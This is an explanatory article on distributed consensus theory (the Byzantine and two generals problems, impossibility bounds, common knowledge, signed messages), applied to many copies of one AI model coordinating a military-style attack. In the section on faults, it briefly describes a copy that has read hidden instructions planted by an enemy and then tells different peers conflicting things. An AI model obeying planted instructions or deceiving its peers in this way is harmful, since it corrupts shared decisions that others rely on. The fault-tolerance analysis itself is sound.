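# The Byzantine generals problem and the limits of agreement among AI copies

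## What does it mean for many copies of an AI to agree?

Distributed computing is the branch of computer science that studies groups of machines that share a task and communicate only by sending messages. One of its central problems is how the machines can agree on a single decision when some of them may break down or send false messages, and some messages may arrive late or never. The best-known version is the Byzantine generals problem, which three computer scientists at the research institute SRI named in 1982. Researchers have proved several theorems showing that, under specific conditions, no method of reaching agreement always works. These theorems apply to any machines that exchange messages, including many running instances of one AI model.

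Suppose a hundred copies of one model each command a unit outside an enemy city. A copy, or instance, is one running AI with its own memory and inputs, started from the same model as the others. The copies win if they all attack and lose nothing if they all hold, but if only some attack, the defenders destroy those units. Each copy watches a different stretch of wall, and sixty see a weak defence while forty see a strong one. The copies are identical, so they all follow the same rule, which is to attack if the defence looks weak. Sixty attack and forty hold because their inputs differed, even though no copy malfunctioned.

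In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave the obvious remedy. Each general sends its observation to all the others, and they all apply the same method, such as a majority vote, to the full list. Generals with the same list then reach the same plan, so if sixty reports favor attacking and forty do not, the whole army attacks. The difficulty is ensuring that the lists are the same, because one lost message, or one general who tells different things to different colleagues, can leave two loyal generals with different lists.

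### When copies act alike in silence

Copies with the same inputs would not need to talk. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the reason in one equation. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding procedure then picks one, usually with numbers from a pseudo-random generator. The output in round r is

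$$Y_r = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r)$$

where S is everything in front of the model (conversation, memory, tool results), P gives the probabilities that a model with weights θ assigns, D is the decoding procedure with its settings λ, and R is the state of the random number generator. If the arithmetic also runs identically, nothing else affects the result. Two copies that match in all of this produce the same tokens, and so take the same action. If the world then returns the same observation to both, they match in the next round as well. They stay in step until the first input that differs.

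Random sampling is the most obvious obstacle to this and the easiest to remove, either by giving every copy the same random seed or by having each always take the most likely token. Variation caused by the server is harder to remove. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which one model, always taking the most likely token, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched.

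Memory that the server keeps between requests has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran eighty multi-step tool-using tasks with and without the usual practice of reusing earlier computations. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. But one model's runs with reuse diverged from its recomputed runs in 37.4 percent of tasks, and in 82.5 percent when the model ran in a compressed four-bit form. Restoring the stored computations made each version repeat exactly. The results fit the rule "same state, same input, same act", but the state included stored computations on the server that no copy could see.

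These numerical differences are tiny, and for most tokens they change nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found their effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. That is awkward for the hundred copies. If the evidence clearly favours attack, they will probably all choose it anyway; if the choice is close, a rounding difference can split them. (This extends a finding about single tokens to whole decisions, which the study did not measure.)

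Engineers can remove the differences so that copies with matching inputs agree without communicating, but this can reduce a server's throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server handled eleven requests, and requiring exact repeatability for one of them cut total output by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) describes a scheduling method with 15 to 324 percent more throughput than earlier methods of its kind.

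No seed or server setting can remove differences in what the copies see, such as two different stretches of wall. Their memories also differ, since a copy that has worked alone for an hour has an hour of history that the others lack. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) saw this in teams of up to five agents, all built on one model, that divided programming work among themselves. Sharing the same weights did not let the agents know what their teammates had just done, and they overwrote one another's files and started tasks whose prerequisites were unfinished. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the work in advance.

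### The problem began with identical machines

The Byzantine generals problem is relevant to copies of one program because the generals are a story about replicated computers. In 1973 NASA asked SRI for a computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft, as SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance* recounts. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the resulting design, in which several processors run the same task separately, and any processor that needs the result takes a vote among the answers, typically two out of three. One broken processor then does no harm, because the two good ones outvote it.

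The vote works only if the non-faulty processors give the same answer, which requires them to start from the same input. The last part of Lamport and colleagues' 1982 paper addresses this problem. Each reading comes from a single physical component, such as a radar, and a faulty component can give different values to different processors. Even a non-faulty component can do this. If two processors read a clock just as it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new. Connecting every processor to the same wire does not help, since a faulty component may put out a borderline voltage that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport and colleagues concluded that the processors must communicate with one another and that two conditions must hold. All non-faulty processors must use the same input value, and if the input component is non-faulty, they must use the value it supplied.

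One faulty clock can keep two good clocks from agreeing. Suppose three processors, A, B and C, synchronize their clocks by regularly resetting each to the median of the three times it reads. A's clock is at 3 seconds past noon, B's is at 1 second past, and C's is faulty, giving 4 to A and 0 to B. A reads 1, 3 and 4, so it stays at 3. B reads 0, 1 and 3, so it stays at 1. If this continues, neither processor ever corrects its clock, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues reported that no cleverer rule for three clocks would fix this.

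The result was a surprise. In a later note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues that first set it out, Lamport recalled that people had generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one, when in fact it takes four. Lamport later framed the problem as one about generals because he had noticed how much attention a puzzle about dining philosophers attracted, according to a note on the 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues.

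For AI copies, the equivalent of the faulty radar may be a web page that changes between two visits, a search tool that returns different results to different callers, or a supervising agent that briefs each copy differently. All hundred copies may reason perfectly from what they received and still disagree.

### The three conditions of consensus

Computer scientists use the word consensus for a precise task. A group has n members, of which at most f are faulty. Each member starts with a value, here "attack" or "hold", and the non-faulty members must each make one irrevocable decision so that three conditions hold:

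- Agreement: no two non-faulty members decide differently.
- Validity: the decision depends on what the members started with. In a common form, if all non-faulty members start with the same value, they must decide on that value.
- Termination: every non-faulty member eventually decides.

Any two of these are easy to satisfy without the third. Copies that always hold, whatever they see, satisfy agreement and termination. Copies that each follow their own observation satisfy validity and termination. Copies that wait forever satisfy agreement and validity. Validity also shows why messages are necessary. Without them, a copy that sees a weak defence must attack, because every other copy may have seen the same, and a copy that sees a strong defence must hold for the same reason. If some copies see a weak defence and others see a strong one, agreement fails.

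The three conditions don't require the decision to be wise, so a hundred copies that attack together on a false report have still reached consensus. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and that a protocol can only ensure that every participant uses the same one.

Agreement is a safety property, meaning that nothing wrong ever happens. (The term has no special connection with AI safety.) Termination is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. If sixty copies attack while forty hold, safety has failed at a definite moment and nothing can repair it. But if the copies are still exchanging messages at nightfall, nobody can yet say that liveness has failed, since they might decide in the next minute. Termination also sets no deadline, so a protocol that takes a year satisfies it, even though that is too slow for an army.

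### Faults and delays

The two most important kinds of fault are crash faults and Byzantine faults. In a crash fault, a member stops and sends nothing more, like a copy whose server loses power halfway through the vote. In a Byzantine fault, a member may do anything, including lie. For example, a copy that has read hidden instructions planted by the enemy might tell half the group "attack" and the other half "hold". Sending conflicting messages like this is called equivocation. A Byzantine fault need not be malicious, as in the case of clock C. A copy that misjudges the wall and honestly reports its judgment to everyone is not faulty in this sense, because it has followed the protocol correctly with a bad input. The number f counts faulty members whatever the cause, so a flaw in the shared weights could in principle make every copy faulty, in which case f would equal n.

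The other assumption concerns time. In a synchronous system, message delays have a known limit, as when the operator of a group of copies in one data centre cuts off any reply after thirty seconds. A copy can then detect a failure from a missing reply. If every copy must start its reply by noon, replies take at most thirty seconds and clocks differ by at most two seconds, a copy that has received nothing by 32 seconds past noon can conclude that the sender failed. The limit has to cover composing a message as well as delivering it, which matters because an AI copy may think for a second or for an hour.

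In an asynchronous system, delays have no limit. Copies that communicate over jammed radio links, with no cap on how long each may think, are close to this case. As Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) pointed out in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, no member of such a system can tell whether another has died or is merely slow. Partial synchrony, the subject of Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1984), lies between synchrony and asynchrony. A limit on delays exists, but either nobody knows it or it holds only from some unknown time on. Copies on an overloaded cloud service are in this position if the overload will end but no one can say when.

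### How to read an impossibility theorem

A protocol is the rule that tells each member what to send and when to decide, given what it has received. The impossibility theorems about consensus share one form: for every protocol, some pattern of inputs, faults and delays makes it violate at least one of the three conditions. The pattern can depend on the protocol, as if an opponent read the protocol before choosing the inputs, which members fail and how long each message takes. Patching the protocol against one pattern doesn't help, because the opponent can then choose another.

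Failure may still be rare. The pattern that prevents a decision may require messages to arrive in one exact order, over and over, and a system might run for years without encountering it. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They took the proof as a reason to adopt more realistic assumptions about timing, or to require less of a solution, such as a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

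Whether a rare pattern deserves attention depends on where the faults come from. If they come from worn-out parts, an engineer can estimate how often the pattern will occur and perhaps accept the risk. Wensley and colleagues were stricter because lives depended on the aircraft. They planned even for behaviour that "may seem unrealistically malicious", and excluded only what they could prove sufficiently improbable. Copies that face an enemy have a stronger reason to be strict, because an enemy who can jam links or corrupt copies will try to produce the pattern.

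Each theorem also holds only under its own assumptions, and small changes to them can overturn the result. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that agreement is impossible if a third or more of the members are faulty. It also gave a method that works with any number of faulty members, provided they cannot alter the messages they pass on. Anyone applying these theorems to AI copies should therefore first check whether the copies fit the assumptions.

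An impossibility result can still hold for AI agents even if its assumptions don't match how they communicate. Fischer and colleagues assumed that every message arrives intact and exactly once. AI agents usually write to one another in ordinary language, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the meaning of their messages can drift from one exchange to the next without any obvious error. If a group cannot guarantee agreement with perfect messages, it cannot do so with vaguer ones. Proofs that a protocol works, however, may not apply to AI copies, because they may depend on a precision that the copies' messages lack.

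## Can two copies be certain of acting together when messages may be lost?

The oldest of these theorems applies even when no member is faulty. Two copies that work perfectly and want the same outcome still cannot be certain of attacking together if the link between them can lose messages. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 in a paper on network communication, using two groups of gangsters as the example. Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, described it with generals, and computer scientists now call it the two generals problem or the coordinated attack problem.

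The usual version comes from Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. With copies in place of the generals, A and B are on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they win, but if only one attacks, it loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. On this night, every messenger gets through. How long will the copies need to arrange an attack?

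Two copies can never be certain of acting together when messages may be lost. Suppose copy A sends "attack at dawn" and copy B receives it. A can't tell that the message arrived, and B won't attack without it, so A won't attack until it hears back. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B can't tell that it did, and A won't attack without it. B therefore waits for an acknowledgement of its acknowledgement, and so on. At every stage, the copy that sent the latest message doesn't know whether it arrived.

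Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* describes the generals as one team with identical interests, playing against nature, which controls whether messages arrive. The problem therefore doesn't come from distrust, and the same description fits two copies of one model with the same goal.

### The proof

The proof rules out every protocol, not just the exchange of acknowledgements. It assumes that the protocol never lets one copy attack without the other, that neither attacks if no message gets through, and that any message may be lost.

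1. Suppose such a protocol sometimes leads to an attack. Of all the nights on which it does, take one with the fewest messages delivered before the attack, and call that number d. Since the copies never attack without messages, d is at least 1.
2. Take the last message delivered before the attack, and say it went from A to B.
3. Now imagine a night that is the same up to that point, except that the enemy captures this messenger and every later one.
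4. A has received exactly the same messages on both nights, at the same times. Its protocol depends only on what it has received and what its clock reads, so it attacks on both.
5. B must then attack too, since the protocol never lets A attack alone. But only d − 1 messages arrived on this night, and d was supposed to be the fewest. The protocol therefore cannot exist.

Capturing the later messengers in step 3 matters because B may send a query when it misses the message, and if that query arrived, A would notice that something was wrong.

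The proof assumes only that messages may be lost, so it applies to a link that drops one message in a billion as well as to one that drops half. It also covers cases where every message arrives. Halpern and Moses concluded that if a protocol guarantees that neither general will attack alone, neither will ever attack.

Random choices, such as sampling tokens, do not help. If we fix in advance the random numbers that both copies will draw, the protocol becomes deterministic and the proof applies. A protocol that is certain never to let one copy attack alone must be safe for every possible draw, so it does not attack on any draw.

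### What the generals would have to know

Halpern and Moses explained the result in terms of what each general knows. In their main definition, a member knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which that member would have seen exactly the same things. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge, written Cφ, is the whole list:

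$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

An old puzzle shows that the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge can matter in practice. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. The second time both say yes, because each reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes at once. Each already knew that someone was muddy, but from the announcement each learned that the other knew it too. Telling each child the same thing in secret would not have helped them.

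In the muddy children puzzle, k levels of knowledge are enough for k muddy children. The generals need common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels, and each delivered message adds only one. When A's order arrives, B knows about it, and when B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows. A thousand delivered messages would give only a thousand levels, so the generals would still lack common knowledge.

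Two theorems make this precise. The first is that under any correct protocol for coordinated attack, whenever the generals attack, their attack is common knowledge between them. When A attacks, it would also have attacked in any other situation where it had seen the same things, and since the protocol is correct, B would have attacked in those situations too. So A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it by the same reasoning. The joint attack therefore cannot happen without both knowing of it. Since both can work this out, each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

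The other theorem concerns networks that do not guarantee communication. Halpern and Moses define these by two conditions. At any moment, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive. And a member that receives nothing for a while can't rule out that nobody else received anything in that time either. Take any course of events r in such a network, up to a time t. Let r⁻ be a course of events with the same starting state and the same clock readings, but in which no message arrives before t. Then for every fact φ and every group G of at least two members,

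$$C_G\varphi \text{ holds at } (r,t) \iff C_G\varphi \text{ holds at } (r^-,t).$$

When messages may be lost, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. The proof removes the delivered messages one at a time, starting with the last. Each removal leaves at least one member of the group with exactly the same history as before. If a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, so a member whose history is unchanged still knows this, and the fact is still common knowledge. The fact therefore remains common knowledge after every message has been removed.

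The generals do not attack on a night without messages, so it isn't common knowledge on that night that they are attacking. By the second theorem, it never becomes common knowledge on any other night either. By the first theorem, they can attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking, so they never attack.

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that the result also holds for machines with finitely many states. For those machines, common knowledge amounts to some finite number of levels of knowledge, and an unreliable network still keeps them from reaching it. The result therefore doesn't depend on the endless list in the definition, which no finite machine could check item by item.

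### Plans made before the copies separate

Copies can still have common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If they all share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Information that designers put into every copy before it joins the network can also be common knowledge.

Together these allow a plan such as "strike at 06:00 whatever happens". If both copies hold that order when they separate, they need no messages. In the original puzzle the generals have no initial plan, a condition that, according to Halpern, is there to prevent this trivial solution. But for real copies, it may be the best solution available.

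Giving each copy the plan is not enough, for the same reason that the father's secret words did not help the children. Each copy must also know that the other has the plan, that the other knows the first has it, and so on. An operator could arrange this by putting the plan in a briefing that every copy receives and knows to be standard. Splitting one running instance in two after it has settled the plan should also work, since both copies would remember making the plan and the split.

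The drawback is that both copies must attack "whatever happens". Suppose that at 05:00 A sees fresh troops arrive behind the wall, out of B's sight, and wants to call off the attack. If A sends "hold" and then holds, the message may get lost, and B will then attack alone. If A waits for an acknowledgement before holding, the same regress arises, now about holding instead of attacking. To be certain of acting with B, A has to attack despite the reinforcements.

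The same reasoning applies to every plan that depends on what one copy learns privately. If no message gets through, B sees the same things whether or not fresh troops have arrived on A's side, so B acts the same way in both cases and A must match it. If we then add delivered messages back one at a time, each addition leaves one copy's history unchanged, so that copy acts as before and the other must match it. So if two copies must be certain of acting alike over a lossy link, their joint action can depend only on what they shared at the start and on what both are sure to observe later. They can use a clock, or a bell if it is common knowledge that neither could miss it, but not A's view of the far side of the wall.

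The copies can still choose a default in advance. A group that fears a lone attack more than a missed chance should hold unless ordered to attack. If the copies expect the 06:00 attack to be right almost every morning, they may prefer to attack unless told otherwise and accept the risk that a cancellation will be lost.

### Can each copy predict the other?

Unlike two human generals, two copies of one model can each work out what the other would think. Perhaps copy A doesn't need copy B's acknowledgement, because A can run B's reasoning itself.

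This works when both copies reason from the same premises and their computations match. If they separate with the same map, forecast and orders but no agreed hour, each can work out the best hour and know that the other will choose it too. They can settle many things this way without discussing them.

But suppose A alone notices a gap in the wall at 05:00 and sends a messenger to tell B. A can predict perfectly that B will attack if the message arrives and hold if it doesn't, but A doesn't know whether it arrived. A also can't assume that B, being identical, will make the same decision, because A's decision is based on a gap that B may not have heard about.

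The theorems already allow for perfect prediction. Halpern and Moses assume a fixed pair of protocols. They treat each general as knowing everything that follows from those protocols and its own history, however much computation it would take to work out, so perfectly simulating the other general would add nothing to that knowledge.

### Sending the order ten times

If the copies can accept a small risk, the problem becomes much easier. A sends the order ten times and then attacks regardless. B attacks if it receives the order at least once. If each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance that none arrives is

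$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.001.$$

With twenty messages the chance is about one in a million, and with forty it is about one in a trillion, but it never reaches zero. Halpern and Moses accepted this kind of solution and thought it simple enough to leave the details to the reader.

Acknowledgements barely reduce the risk that one copy attacks alone. Suppose that B, on receiving the order, sends ten acknowledgements and attacks, while A attacks only if at least one acknowledgement arrives. A no longer risks attacking alone, but B does, if the order gets through and all ten acknowledgements are lost. The chance of that is 1023/1024 × 1/1024, or 0.000976, compared with A's earlier risk of 0.000977.

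Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the stakes. Suppose a joint victory is worth 1, holding is worth 0, and a lone attack is worth −100. With ten messages and no acknowledgements, attacking is worth about 0.90 on average, so the copies should attack. If a lone attack is worth −10,000 instead, the average falls to about −8.8 and they should hold. Sending twenty messages raises it to 0.99. For most purposes, sending a few more messages takes little effort and makes certainty unnecessary.

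The weak point is the assumption that messages fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy jams the link all night and blocks all ten messages, the chance that B hears nothing is about 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and no number of extra messages can bring it below 1 percent. For a related reason, Halpern explains, computer scientists usually leave probabilities out of the problem, since real messages often fail because of congestion and the probability of congestion is extremely hard to estimate. A figure such as one in a trillion is no more reliable than the model of the link used to calculate it.

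### Weaker forms of common knowledge

Real attacks rarely need to begin at exactly the same instant, and exact simultaneity is a strong requirement even when no message is ever lost. Suppose, as in an example from Fagin and colleagues, that the link from copy A to copy B always delivers within two seconds, that both copies know this, and that A sends an order with no time written on it. After two seconds, A knows that B has the order. But B can't tell whether the order took two seconds or no time at all, so B must wait two seconds after receiving it to be sure that A knows. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another two seconds, so the copies never reach common knowledge. The same would be true if the limit were one nanosecond.

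Writing the time on the message solves this, because the obstacle was uncertainty about timing rather than the delay itself. If both copies read the same clock and the order is marked "sent at 05:00:00", then at 05:00:02 it is common knowledge that A sent it.

But no two real clocks agree perfectly. Halpern and Moses proved that in a system with any such imprecision, however small, nothing becomes common knowledge that wasn't so at the start. Strictly, this applies even to the 06:00 strike, since copies whose clocks differ by a second will strike a second apart, though the difference usually doesn't matter. Fagin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sense of this. One is to measure time more coarsely, in minutes instead of nanoseconds, if the task allows it. The other is to ask for a weaker kind of coordination, and with it a weaker kind of common knowledge.

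Common knowledge within a time window means, roughly, that all members learn a fact within some interval ε of one another and know that they do. It lets them act within ε of each other. If every message arrives within two seconds, A can send "attack" and attack immediately, B can attack on receiving the order, and the two attacks begin at most two seconds apart. This guarantee requires a known limit on message delay.

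If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, the copies can still have eventual common knowledge, in which every member knows the fact at some point. This guarantees that if one copy acts, the other will act sooner or later. That is little use for attacking a wall together, because B might arrive a week late, but it is enough for copies that keep a shared record and need every version to include the same entry eventually.

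Timestamped common knowledge means that every member knows the fact when its own clock reads a given time T. If the clocks are identical, this amounts to full common knowledge at T. If they are within ε of each other, it gives common knowledge within a window of ε, and if each clock merely reaches T at some point, it gives eventual common knowledge. T can also be a step in a procedure, such as the end of round three, which suits copies that work in numbered rounds.

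None of these forms helps the two generals, because messages between them may never arrive. Halpern and Moses proved that even if the generals ask only that whenever one attacks, the other eventually will, the only protocols that guarantee this are ones in which neither ever attacks. Copies on a poor link can do better if they keep resending and the link is sure to let a message through eventually. The link then behaves like a reliable one with no known limit on its delays.

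## How many compromised copies can a group survive?

In the Byzantine generals problem, every message arrives, but some of the generals may be traitors. A traitor here is any copy with a Byzantine fault, such as one whose server the enemy has taken over. This differs from the coordinated attack problem, where the two generals trust each other but have an unreliable link.

The number of traitors a group can survive depends mostly on whether the copies can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. Suppose there are a hundred copies and a known limit on message delays. Without signatures, they can survive at most 33 traitors. With signatures, they can pass on one commander's order consistently however many traitors there are, but to vote on what they have all seen, they can survive at most 49.

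### One commander and its lieutenants

Because a traitor can spoil a vote by telling different colleagues different things, Lamport and colleagues studied how a single member can get its report to all the others. One copy, the commander, sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order it sends.

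Interactive consistency (IC) has two conditions. IC1 requires all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order, and IC2 requires them to obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. When the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. When the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants may obey any order, as long as they all obey the same one. A group that can meet both conditions for one commander can also hold a vote. Each copy takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use this as my observation", so all the loyal copies count the same list of observations.

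Lamport and colleagues made three assumptions about messages:

- A1: Every message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it.
- A2: The receiver knows who sent it.
- A3: A receiver can tell when a message is missing.

These assumptions are generous. A1 rules out the lossy link that made agreement impossible for the two generals, and A1 and A2 together keep a traitor from interfering with messages between two other copies. A3, which requires a known limit on delays, means that a traitor gains little by staying silent, because the others notice and substitute a default order, here "hold". But a traitor can still write anything in its own messages, including false reports of what others told it. Lamport and colleagues called these oral messages, because nobody can check a report of what someone else said.

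### Three copies cannot survive one traitor

Take a commander and two lieutenants, and compare two nights.

On the first night the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander told me to hold." IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

On the second night, the commander is the traitor. It orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to hold. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander told me to hold."

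Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages on both nights, so it must attack on the second night too. But on that night the commander tells Lieutenant 2 to hold, while Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. For all Lieutenant 2 knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so it must hold. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things, which violates IC1.

Further discussion doesn't help, because on the first night the traitor can say whatever a loyal Lieutenant 2 would have said on the second. *Byzantine Agreement Is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains that if two members accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust.

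Lamport and colleagues gave this argument but warned readers not to rely on it. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong than in this one. For a rigorous proof they cited the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues, which shows that three members fail even if they can exchange messages forever.

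Decentralized Thoughts credits the modern form of the result to Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, who found much simpler proofs in the mid-1980s. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) give a short argument that works by copying the members. In its version of the problem, each member starts with its own value, and if all loyal members start with the same value, they must decide on it.

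1. Suppose three programs, P, Q and R, always reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Run two copies of each and connect the six in a ring: P, Q, R, P′, Q′, R′ and back to P. Start the first three with "hold" and the other three with "attack". Each program has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so it can't tell the ring from the triangle it was written for.
2. To Q and R, the ring looks like a triangle in which P is a traitor that behaves one way towards Q and another way towards R. Both started with "hold", so both must hold.
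3. To P′ and Q′, it looks like a triangle in which R is the traitor. Both started with "attack", so both must attack.
4. To R and P′, it looks like a triangle in which Q is the traitor. Both are loyal, so they must decide alike. But R holds and P′ attacks, so the three programs cannot exist.

The ring only has to run and place each pair of neighbours in a situation that could occur. The ring as a whole doesn't have to reach agreement.

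### From three copies to any number

Suppose a protocol let nine copies survive three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating three copies. If one general is a traitor, it controls only three simulated copies, which the protocol can survive. The loyal generals would do whatever their simulated copies decide, so three generals would survive one traitor. That is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

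The argument works whenever the group splits into three parts of at most f members each, that is, whenever n is 3f or less. A group that must survive f traitors therefore needs

$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

Four copies can survive one traitor, seven can survive two, and a hundred can survive 33. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982) pointed out in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* that if the traitors exceed the limit, agreement can fail without any loyal member noticing. The copies have to choose in advance how many traitors to tolerate (f), and nothing in the protocol confirms that f is high enough.

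Lamport and colleagues proved that approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement, so the same bound applies. Suppose the commander sends a time of attack, and the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time it sent. The proof shows how three generals who could do this could also agree exactly.

Using the supposed approximate method, the commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "hold". A lieutenant that gets 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one that gets 1:50 or later holds. A lieutenant that gets a time in between asks the other what it decided and does the same, or holds if the other is undecided too. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant gets a time within ten minutes of the one sent and obeys without having to ask. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants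 are loyal and their times differ by at most ten minutes, so one can't get 1:10 or earlier while the other gets 1:50 or later. Either way, the loyal lieutenants act alike. Three generals with one traitor cannot guarantee that, so the approximate method cannot exist.

The three clocks that drifted apart in SRI's aircraft computer were an example of this, since they only had to stay close together. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the same bound holds for a very weak form of agreement, in which the starting values constrain the decision only when no participant is faulty.

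### Four copies and one traitor

Adding a fourth copy lets the group survive one compromised copy. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what it received. Each lieutenant then has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and follows the majority.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 gets "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and perhaps "hold" from Lieutenant 3. Two of the three messages are "attack", so it attacks. Lieutenant 2 attacks for the same reason, whatever Lieutenant 3 tells it.

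Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "hold" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal, so they report their orders truthfully to one another. Each counts two votes for attacking and one for holding, so they all attack. If the commander instead sends Lieutenant 3 nothing, Lieutenant 3 treats this as "hold" and reports "hold" to the others, so all three hold.

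The lieutenants can agree in this way without finding the traitor. In the second case, Lieutenant 1 knows that someone lied, but it can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or Lieutenant 2 misreported the order it received.

With more than one traitor, a single exchange of reports is not enough, because a traitorous lieutenant may give different reports to different lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues solved this by treating each report as a new order. In a group of seven with two traitors, each of the six lieutenants acts as commander of the other five and sends them the order it received, using the method for one traitor. If the original commander was a traitor, at most one lieutenant is also a traitor, so the method works and the loyal ones all end up with the same list. If the original commander was loyal, two of the six lieutenants may be traitors, which is too many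 for full agreement. But the four loyal lieutenants still get their own reports through to one another, and those reports are a majority of the six.

Every additional traitor adds another layer of reports about reports, and the number of messages explodes:

| Copies | Traitors survived | Messages in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 30 + 120 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 | 3,609 |

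These totals cover one commander's order. If four copies each vote, they must run the method four times, which takes 36 messages. With a hundred copies and 33 traitors, even one order would take more than 10⁶⁵ messages, far too many to send.

The problem itself does not require this explosion in messages. Dolev and colleagues found a method that needs far less communication and still works when just under a third of the copies are traitors. The commander sends a mark to mean "attack" and nothing to mean "hold". The copies then tell each other whose marks they have seen, and count these claims against two thresholds, which depend on f, the maximum number of traitors. If f + 1 copies make a claim, at least one of them is loyal, so it is safe to repeat. If 2f + 1 copies make it, at least f + 1 of those are loyal, so every other copy will hear it from enough colleagues to repeat it too. Each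 copy sends each possible claim to each colleague at most once, so a hundred copies need about a million short claims. This method is slower, taking 2f + 3 rounds, or 69 rounds for 33 traitors, compared with 34 for the older method.

### Signed messages

The proofs for three members depend on the traitor's freedom to misreport what others said. Lamport and colleagues also considered what happens without that freedom, and added a fourth assumption:

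- A4: Nobody can forge a loyal member's signature or alter its signed messages undetected, and anyone can check a signature.

With signed orders, three copies can survive one traitor. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "hold" for Lieutenant 2, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both then have two contradictory orders signed by the commander, which proves that the commander is a traitor, so both fall back on "hold". If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant has no contradictory order to show.

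*The Dolev-Strong Protocol*, a set of lecture notes by Roughgarden (2021), describes a method that works for any number of traitors. The method assumes that every member has its own secret key, that the matching public keys are common knowledge from the start, and that messages arrive within a known time. The ring argument also fails when messages are signed. To fool two loyal members, the traitor would have to simulate the other four programs in the ring, and Roughgarden explains that it can't forge the signatures this would require.

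A signed order can still split the group if it arrives too late to be relayed. Suppose at most one copy is a traitor, and the copies use two rounds and accept any order that bears the commander's signature. A traitorous commander can send nothing in the first round, then send a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone at the last moment. Lieutenant 1 has no time to show the order to the others, so it attacks while they hold.

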